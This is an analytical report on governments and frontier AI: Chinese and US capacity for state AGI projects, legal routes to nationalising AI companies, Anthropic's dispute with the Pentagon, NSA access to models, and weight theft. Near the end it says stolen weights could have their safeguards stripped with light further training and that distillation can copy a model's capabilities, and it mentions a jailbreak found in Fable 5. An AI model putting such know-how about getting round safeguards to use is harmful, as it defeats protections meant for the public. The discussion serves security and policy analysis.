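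The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, but China has much less compute. In March 2025 China accounted for about 15% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and the United States for about 75%. LineShine, a state-owned scientific supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the Top500 ranking since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. But that ranking measures high-precision arithmetic for scientific simulation, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic.

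State-backed laboratories also train language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded with support from the city government and the science ministry, announced a very large model called Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops a series called InternLM. The best-known Chinese models now come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Those companies depend on the Communist Party's goodwill. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and that businesses need to show loyalty to survive. He gives DeepSeek as an example of an innovative company with weak political connections and little legal protection. Such a company would have few means of refusing if party officials told it what to train or asked for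 its weights.

The argument that China has a central AGI programme rests mainly on the state's ability to run one. Beijing controls much of the banking system, and in 2023 it created a National Data Administration to coordinate how organisations share and use data. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) points out that private investment figures are not directly comparable with state-backed finance. Those figures would therefore not reveal a state effort. Pilz and colleagues say Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their AI supercomputers. All of this is consistent with a secret programme but is not direct evidence of one.

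Published Chinese policy seems aimed at spreading AI through the economy. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists national initiatives from 2015 to 2018 in areas including manufacturing, internet services, robots and consumer goods. That list is old, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also concentrates on getting industries and public services to adopt AI. Provinces and cities carry out much of this policy, which fits poorly with a single central laboratory. On the public record, a broad industrial policy is therefore more likely than a central AGI programme.

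However, China could start a state AI project without building anything new. If officials decided which company received the scarce chips and what it trained with them, they would be running a state project inside a private company. Outsiders would see the same company names and perhaps the same products.

### Does central control slow invention?

Frey argues more broadly that AI would progress more slowly if a state took charge of it. He says central planners can improve a technology whose direction is already clear, but breakthroughs come from many independent groups trying different things. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, yet its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, fell behind Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes.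 Japan lost ground when innovation moved to software. France and Italy also did well with state direction while they were catching up, but did badly once they had to invent.

These are broad comparisons between countries that differed in many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of central control. Frey's evidence from AI is also outdated. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a verified score of 97.5% on the original version in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Frey could reply that the improvement came from new training methods as well as size, and that competing companies developed those methods.

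*Why China Succeeds* (2026), which advocates the Chinese model, argues the opposite. The state's 863 Program funded research on batteries and electric vehicles from 1992 to 2010, and China now leads the world in both. State control of finance also let the government steer money towards industry for decades, when private investors might have given up. This success still fits Frey's account fairly well. Sony had already commercialised the lithium-ion battery in 1991, so Chinese researchers were mostly improving a known technology and making it cheaper.

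The Manhattan Project is harder for Frey to explain, because a secret government programme produced something nobody had built before. Its scientists knew from published physics that a chain reaction was probably possible, and they tried several methods of enriching uranium and producing plutonium in parallel. A central project can therefore explore if its leaders fund competing approaches.

Central control would not hinder development much if AGI mostly requires more chips and careful engineering. Levin and Maas expected a crash programme to work once research reached that stage. If AGI needs several new ideas, a single secret laboratory would be less likely to find them than a dozen competing companies, and it could keep up only by taking their discoveries.

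### Are agencies secretly decades ahead?

Some people suspect that an intelligence agency already has far more advanced AI than any company, mostly because agencies have had long leads in cryptography. At GCHQ, James Ellis proposed public-key cryptography in 1970 and Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, while academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977. By the mid-1970s the NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academics published around 1990. These leads lasted roughly four to sixteen years and came from the work of small groups of mathematicians with little equipment.

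Modern AI needs an enormous amount of equipment. xAI's Colossus had more than 50 times the performance of Summit, the world's leading AI machine in 2019. To match Colossus in 2019, an agency would have needed about 50 Summits, with 1.4 million chips, 650 megawatts of electricity and around $10 billion of hardware. Twenty years before Colossus, suitable chips did not exist.

An agency might instead have found a much more efficient way to train models. To match Colossus with a single Summit, it would have needed a method about 50 times more efficient than the public one, and thousands of outside researchers would have had to miss it for years. An agency could quite plausibly have a secret lead of months in some technique, but not a lead of decades in the whole field.

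Agencies' own behaviour also suggests that they are not decades ahead of commercial developers. Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for its model, and American intelligence agencies installed GPT-4, which would be of little use to an organisation that far ahead. This evidence is not conclusive, since the staff who buy commercial software might know nothing about a compartmented programme in their own agency.

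*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects, five of them in China. Nine had military connections, mostly through basic research, and none was a major strategic military programme. The survey is now six years old, and it relied on openly published information, mainly in English, so it could have missed a well-hidden project.

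Better evidence would include large shipments of advanced chips with no identifiable buyer, a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts for an unnamed tenant, or a group of leading AI researchers who stop publishing and take government jobs. Leaked budgets or test results would be stronger still. An agency might also reveal the system by using it, for instance by repeatedly breaking into networks in ways that the best public models could not reproduce. A single remarkable hack would prove little, because skilled humans could also have done it. Official confirmation could take decades. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, 24 years after Cocks found his method.

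## Could a government take over development from private companies?

Companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, so the fastest way for a government to control frontier AI would be to take over work already under way. The US government can buy AI, require companies to fill its orders first and exclude a supplier from defence work, but it would almost certainly need an act of Congress to take over a company's research. Several groups have predicted or proposed a national project, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried a milder form of coercion on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

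### Plans for a national project

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected a smoother process, in which the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. Its relationship with the defence department would resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

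He thought the risk of theft was almost enough by itself to require such a project. He expected Chinese intelligence to eventually make stealing the weights its top priority, and thought a private company probably couldn't stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that similarly found that protecting weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. But a company can accept that help and keep control of its research. American defence contractors already follow government security rules while remaining private.

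Aschenbrenner also argued that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that only the state had a tested chain of command for such weapons. To show how quickly Washington can change course, he pointed to early 2020, when, within weeks, Congress went from neglecting Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it. The example shows that Congress can spend quickly, but merging several companies and moving their staff to a secure site is much harder than sending out money.

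The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposes a Manhattan Project-like programme that would centralise much less than its name suggests. Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill the programme's orders before anyone else's. The commission named no agency to run the programme. Companies would keep their staff and models, and the programme would become a state project only if the contracts gave officials most of the important decisions.

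The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted the government to run several AGI programmes in parallel. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposes that one of them be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. A general would lead it and the president's "AI Czar" would oversee it, an arrangement modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. The think tank believed the country could afford several programmes because AGI was not purely a matter of hardware. That looks optimistic now that companies spend more than 1% of GDP on AI data centres and equipment. On nationalisation, the memo recommends only that the government clarify its own role and the private sector's.

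*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, contains the most detailed plan and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a project, with support from the NSA, the CIA and others. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some government staff, doubted that the government could run the work day to day. Under the plan, companies would therefore do the research, while officials supervised security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Investors would receive profits from models that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

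Some people inside the companies wanted a government takeover. One researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour of a laboratory and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research.

None of these plans would put an intelligence agency in charge. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises would have the agencies protect the project from spies, which would involve vetting and monitoring its staff. An agency with that job would still be well placed to learn everything about the models, and perhaps to copy them.

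Funding may be the hardest obstacle. The Harrises noted that the largest data centre companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They thought Congress would pay for a project on that scale only after AI had shown abilities obviously comparable to weapons of mass destruction. They warned that it would then be too late to build secure facilities. A government that waited that long might therefore take over a company after its secrets had leaked.

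### What the law allows

The US government has several ways to gain influence over an AI company, but most of them don't come close to letting officials decide what the company trains.

| Power | What the government could decide | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | How it uses a model it pays for, and on which network | The company can decline to sign |
| Shares | Whatever its votes or special rights cover | Owners must agree to sell, or Congress must authorise a compulsory purchase with compensation |
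| Control of compute | Which foreign buyers get advanced chips, and in an emergency who gets them at home | Export law doesn't cover domestic sales, and rationing a civilian market requires formal findings by the president |
| Defense Production Act | Whose orders a supplier fills first | The act doesn't clearly cover products a company doesn't offer |
| Classification of research | Who may see or publish the results | It generally covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays for |
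| Nationalisation | Everything the owners and managers now decide | It needs an act of Congress and fair compensation |

Government ownership of shares in AI companies came under discussion in 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Some senior Trump administration officials had also reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

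A government's control over a company does not always depend on how much of it the government owns. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In the same year it received a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company that let officials block training runs and model releases would give them more control over AI than owning half the ordinary shares and leaving decisions to the directors.

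The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order in 2025. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

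It is doubtful whether the government could use the act to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that an unrestricted model is a different product. The government could reply that it was ordering the same software with different contract terms. This argument would be weaker if the developer had to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

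The government would find it difficult to classify research that a company had paid for itself. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, officials can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, but an AI company can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Free speech law is another barrier. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it relied on a nuclear secrecy law that has no equivalent for AI. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

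The leading precedent on seizure also dates from the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. President Wilson had such authority when he took control of the railways in 1917. The owners kept their shares and received compensation, and the government returned the lines in 1920. Such temporary control would suit an AI emergency better than permanent ownership and cost less.

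Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Harrises' figures imply an annual federal discretionary budget of a little over $1.5 trillion. A government that bought a company would own the weights and the chips, but the researchers could resign, leaving it with a model that it could run but might struggle to improve.

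Chinese officials can restrict a company without going through these steps. The Harrises cite reports from early 2025 that DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports because the employees might know state secrets. Local governments reportedly called headhunters who approached its staff and told them to stop, and would-be investors reportedly had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee. If these reports are accurate, the authorities had considerable control over who could leave, join or fund the company while it stayed in private hands. It is unclear from the reports whether officials also chose what DeepSeek trained.

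### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July. In September they began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

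Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been describing the company's standard terms and not its final offer, but the two accounts conflict on how much the military would have given up by accepting Anthropic's conditions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but refused to give the defence department unrestricted access. He said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. After this refusal, defence secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, according to an article posted on libretechni.ca.

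Hegseth instead formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws in March 2026, after he and Trump had accused the company of endangering national security in late February. The label, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The war with Iran was about to begin, and the military used Anthropic's models to support operations there even after the talks had collapsed.

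Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found no "articulable basis" for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

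The Washington case depended partly on a phrase in the procurement law about suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

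The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, a theoretical power shared by every company that trains and updates its own models. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

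On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

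By November 2026 the Pentagon had punished Anthropic without getting what it had asked for. Anthropic said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But Anthropic kept its restrictions, and investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion. The Pentagon had less access to Claude than before because it had begun removing the model from its systems, and Michael said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The ban didn't cover the rest of the federal government, and Michael had said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, was a separate matter for the whole government.

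A company with fewer civilian customers might well have given in. If the ruling stands, other developers will know that the Pentagon can exclude them for limits they have stated openly, and some may drop those limits before anyone threatens them. That would give the government more say over how it uses commercial models, but it would not let officials decide what a company trains or when it releases a model, which a state project would.

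### The case against a takeover

In his R Street Institute analysis, Adam Thierer objects to partial government ownership almost as strongly as to full nationalisation. Like Frey, he thinks innovation depends on many competitors trying different things. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and methods to support. He would address the risks of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

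His argument is strongest against permanent government ownership of the whole industry, which most advocates of a national project don't want. Aschenbrenner expected private companies to develop civilian uses after an initial emergency, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in its airliners. But a project that merged the leading laboratories would end competition among them just when Aschenbrenner thought the most important research would take place.

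*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies directly to Aschenbrenner and disputes his prediction more than his preferences. A state needs to control a whole industry only if the industry's basic product is itself the secret. AGI might instead be a general input, "intelligence on tap" that armed forces combine with their own data and equipment. The government could then keep its military applications secret and buy the intelligence from companies, as it buys electricity. A government trying to keep AGI from China would also have to find a step that China couldn't reproduce. Scaffolding, the software built around a model, seems a poor candidate.

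Chips and model weights are better candidates for government control. The United States restricts chip exports without owning the companies that design the chips. Weights are harder to protect. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for much stronger security, but it doesn't settle whether the government should also decide what research gets done.

The Trump administration has favoured a "pro-growth approach" to AI, while Amodei has called for regulation of all American frontier companies, CNA reported. The administration's preference for light regulation does not rule out a takeover. It has blacklisted one of the leading developers and reportedly discussed taking shares in several, so it appears to object more to general rules than to power over particular companies. A takeover could begin with one company.

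Aschenbrenner expected Washington to be seriously debating an AGI Manhattan Project by around 2026 or 2027, with work under way by 2028 at the latest. The debate began roughly when he expected, but no merger has followed. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public makes one harder to arrange, because many more owners would have to accept the terms. The forecasting workshop's 34% for a government-led project does not directly estimate the chance of nationalisation, because it includes projects run through contracts and excludes seizures of finished systems. Aschenbrenner thought proof of Chinese spying inside the laboratories, or a frightening demonstration of what a model could do, might be enough to make Congress act.

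## How much access do intelligence agencies have to models built by others?

In 2026 the NSA reportedly used a frontier model that was not available to the public, then lost access to the model's successor when another part of the US government restricted the company that made it. The agency also gained a formal role in testing new models before their release. Both kinds of access depend on companies that keep the weights and decide what to train next. An agency that stole a model would not need the developer's cooperation, but it would get less than the developer has.

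### Who tests new models

The older of two American testing arrangements is run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can look for national security risks, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the new agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

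CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. But Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji told CNN that it has far fewer technical staff and much less compute than the companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

President Trump created the second arrangement on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concentrates on hacking ability and works in five steps:

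1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
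5. The developer and the government can together choose those partners.

The programme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. Mondaq's legal analysis, *new executive order sets voluntary framework for ai oversight and cybersecurity*, explains that the fifth step also gives officials influence over the companies' other customers.

The order gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role, so the most important technical judgement belongs to an intelligence agency, the NSA, instead of a civilian standards body. There is a good practical reason for this, because the NSA knows more about hacking than any standards office. But the agency also has an interest in using the models it assesses.

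The detailed rules are secret. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September.

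### May the testers use what they test?

The public text of the order does not settle whether officials with early access to a model may do more than test it. Early access is subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, among others, so a developer could presumably insist on testing only. The unpublished framework may contain a standard rule or leave it to each agreement.

A separate directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promotes operational use. Signed three days after the order, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also sets a deadline for changing their procurement rules to close the gap between what the public and their own staff can use, so the White House evidently thought national security staff were behind ordinary customers.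 The memorandum does not mention models supplied under the testing programme, and it would not by itself override a developer's conditions.

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He was discussing talks with developers to carry out the testing order, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the 30-day arrangement was running. He also did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His remark is therefore only weak evidence of what access the agency already has.

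The testing programme has at least one exception. In August the White House told developers that it would exclude models with publicly available weights, which the NSA can download like anyone else.

According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA could use the model through a service on the company's computers, run it in a government-controlled environment, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Such testing is already practical work, because the agency can act on the flaws the model finds. It can repair a flaw in a network straight away, and it can report a flaw in widely used software to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. A ban on operational use would therefore be incomplete unless it also covered the test results.

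The order does provide for some of those results by setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with NSA participation, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not require the NSA to report every flaw it finds.

In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief said the agency wants AI to help its analysts search vast stores of data, a use unrelated to testing. He expected tasks that take days or weeks to become "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

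### The reported $9 billion

Reports that intelligence agencies would get billions of dollars to test AI go back to a May 2026 New York Times article that relied on unnamed sources. According to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi chip AI per la NSA e accordo con Anthropic?*, an Italian account of the article, the White House had asked for $9 billion to buy Nvidia chips for the CIA and the NSA because the agencies could not test the latest models or provide them as espionage tools on their existing computers. Congress had to approve the $9 billion, but $800 million was already available for urgent purchases of computing capacity.

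The $9 billion was a request for hardware that could be used for testing, everyday intelligence work or training, so it is wrong to describe it as money already spent on testing.

The $9 billion equals 11% of the national intelligence budget requested for 2027, but only 1.2% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip ($7 billion for 200,000 chips). At that price, $9 billion would buy about 257,000 chips and $800 million about 23,000. The newer chips probably cost more, so the real numbers would be lower, although each chip would also do more computation.

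A purchase on that scale would give the two agencies enough hardware to train a model as large as those of early 2025, if they had the staff and the method. The agencies reportedly intended to use models that companies had already trained, but they could later use the same chips to train their own. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs, and it orders a plan for secure facilities that can run next-generation systems at scale.

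### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organisations, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones, according to *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026).

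It is less clear how widely the model was used. Katz reported that, according to another source, other parts of the intelligence community used it too. Reuters interpreted the Axios report as describing wider use within the Defense Department and could not immediately verify it, according to The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*. It was also unclear how the NSA used the model, though most organisations with access used it to search their own systems for flaws.

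By May the White House had reportedly allowed the NSA to keep using Claude models and planned a contract to secure its access. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to disable both for all users. The two were built on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for approved cyber defence work (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*).

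Officials had acted after an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the technique also worked on models that had been on sale for months. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

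An export order can affect users in the United States because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there as an export. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, and it has foreign employees too. This is probably why it switched the models off altogether.

The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 while using it to look for weaknesses in software, according to a New York Times report cited in New Zealand Star's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*. The article also cites an anonymous US official, who told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government networks "within hours" during tests. The loss may not have affected the whole agency, since *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) refers only to parts of it.

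On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. An annex to his letter listed them, but Semafor did not report whether the NSA was included. By 1 July Commerce had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access to both models (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). This removed the legal obstacle, so the NSA could probably have resumed using Mythos 5. It is not publicly known whether it did, because in August Kosiba would not identify the models the agency was using.

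The episode shows that a contract with a supplier cannot guarantee an agency continued access to a model. NSPM-11, signed a week before the export order, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off an AI system their staff rely on. In this case, Anthropic switched off the model because of a decision by the NSA's own government. Better coordination in Washington might have prevented the cut-off. A copy of the weights on NSA computers would have given more protection, though the agency would still have needed Anthropic for updates.

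Having several suppliers also helps an agency keep its access. By early May OpenAI was offering its most advanced models to vetted users at every level of government. The NSA could switch to one of them if it did the same work well enough.

A company that can withdraw its model also has some influence over how an agency uses it. If the company found out that an agency was using the model to spy on citizens illegally, it could threaten to cut off the service. An agency with its own copy would not face that threat. The White House understandably wants this protection, since soldiers should not lose a system in the middle of a battle. But the protection would also remove one of the few checks from outside government on an agency that uses a model in secret.

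### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". As with the Genesis awards, "super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI in general. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
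- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and one of its main voices in the dispute with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said in a social media post that it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

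By 19 October the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's Semafor article *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

The task force coordinates policy. Neither Fortune nor Semafor reported that it builds, trains or runs models, so despite its name it is not a state project. But its chairman, Clayton, has two roles that can conflict. He coordinates intelligence agencies that want quick, broad access to commercial models, and he now also leads the group deciding how to apply the law to the companies that sell them. A company might offer the agencies better terms in the hope of more lenient treatment, even if no one asks.

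### Access outside the United States

According to Katz, Britain's signals intelligence staff say they can use Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. As in the American programme, spies have gained access to a model through an organisation set up for testing. Britain's access also depends on an American company and American export policy. European officials and other allies complained about this kind of dependence in June, when they did not know whether or when the US government would let them have Mythos 5.

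Chinese agencies have broader legal powers to access models made in China. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work, and developers must submit many chatbots to the internet regulator before offering them to the public. It is unknown how often intelligence agencies use such powers to obtain a company's weights, and the powers would not help them get a better model from an American company.

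### Stealing the weights

In 2024, RAND published a widely used scale for rating the security of model weights. Each level describes the strongest attack a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Type of attack | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
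| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. It cited two people familiar with the matter, whose account Reuters could not verify. If they were right, the two companies could at best stop criminals and disloyal employees. A capable foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of getting in, even if the theft were not its top priority. The most expensive attack on the scale costs no more than about 1.2% of the annual US national intelligence budget, so several large states could afford one.

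The ratings describe the companies' defences and are not evidence that anyone has stolen the weights. A theft could go unnoticed for a long time because the owner would still have the original file.

Running a stolen model takes much less hardware than training it. Developers keep the size of their largest models secret, but a model with two trillion weights (the numbers it learns in training), each stored in one byte, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 25 chips. Four standard servers with eight chips each would hold them and leave some room for working data. At $35,000 per chip, those 32 chips would cost about $1.1 million.

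A thief with little compute could run one copy, which might be enough to search for software flaws or translate intercepted messages, but not to read a whole country's communications. With 10,000 chips, a thief could run about 300 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. Automated AI research would need more chips, because it would involve running thousands of copies as well as their experiments. A state without a large data centre would therefore find a stolen model useful but could not use it to overtake the company it stole from.

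An agency short of staff could probably still run a stolen model with a small team of good engineers, if it also stole the accompanying software. The team could then remove many of the safeguards with a little further training, as researchers have repeatedly done with open models, and might end up with a less restricted version than paying customers have. But designing the next model takes experienced researchers and records of what the company tried. For a state with plenty of chips but weaker methods, those records could be more useful than the weights.

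A stolen copy would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so anyone who had stolen the first model in April would have been a generation behind by June.

Another way to take a capability without permission is distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. An attacker can do this through ordinary customer accounts, without breaking into the company. But the imitation is usually weaker than the original in some ways, and the attacker has to pay for the training. NSPM-11 lists such attacks among the threats that agencies should help companies resist. It allows the agencies to help vet staff, take part in simulated attacks and strengthen data centres. This help would make foreign theft harder, and would also teach the NSA a great deal about the companies' defences.

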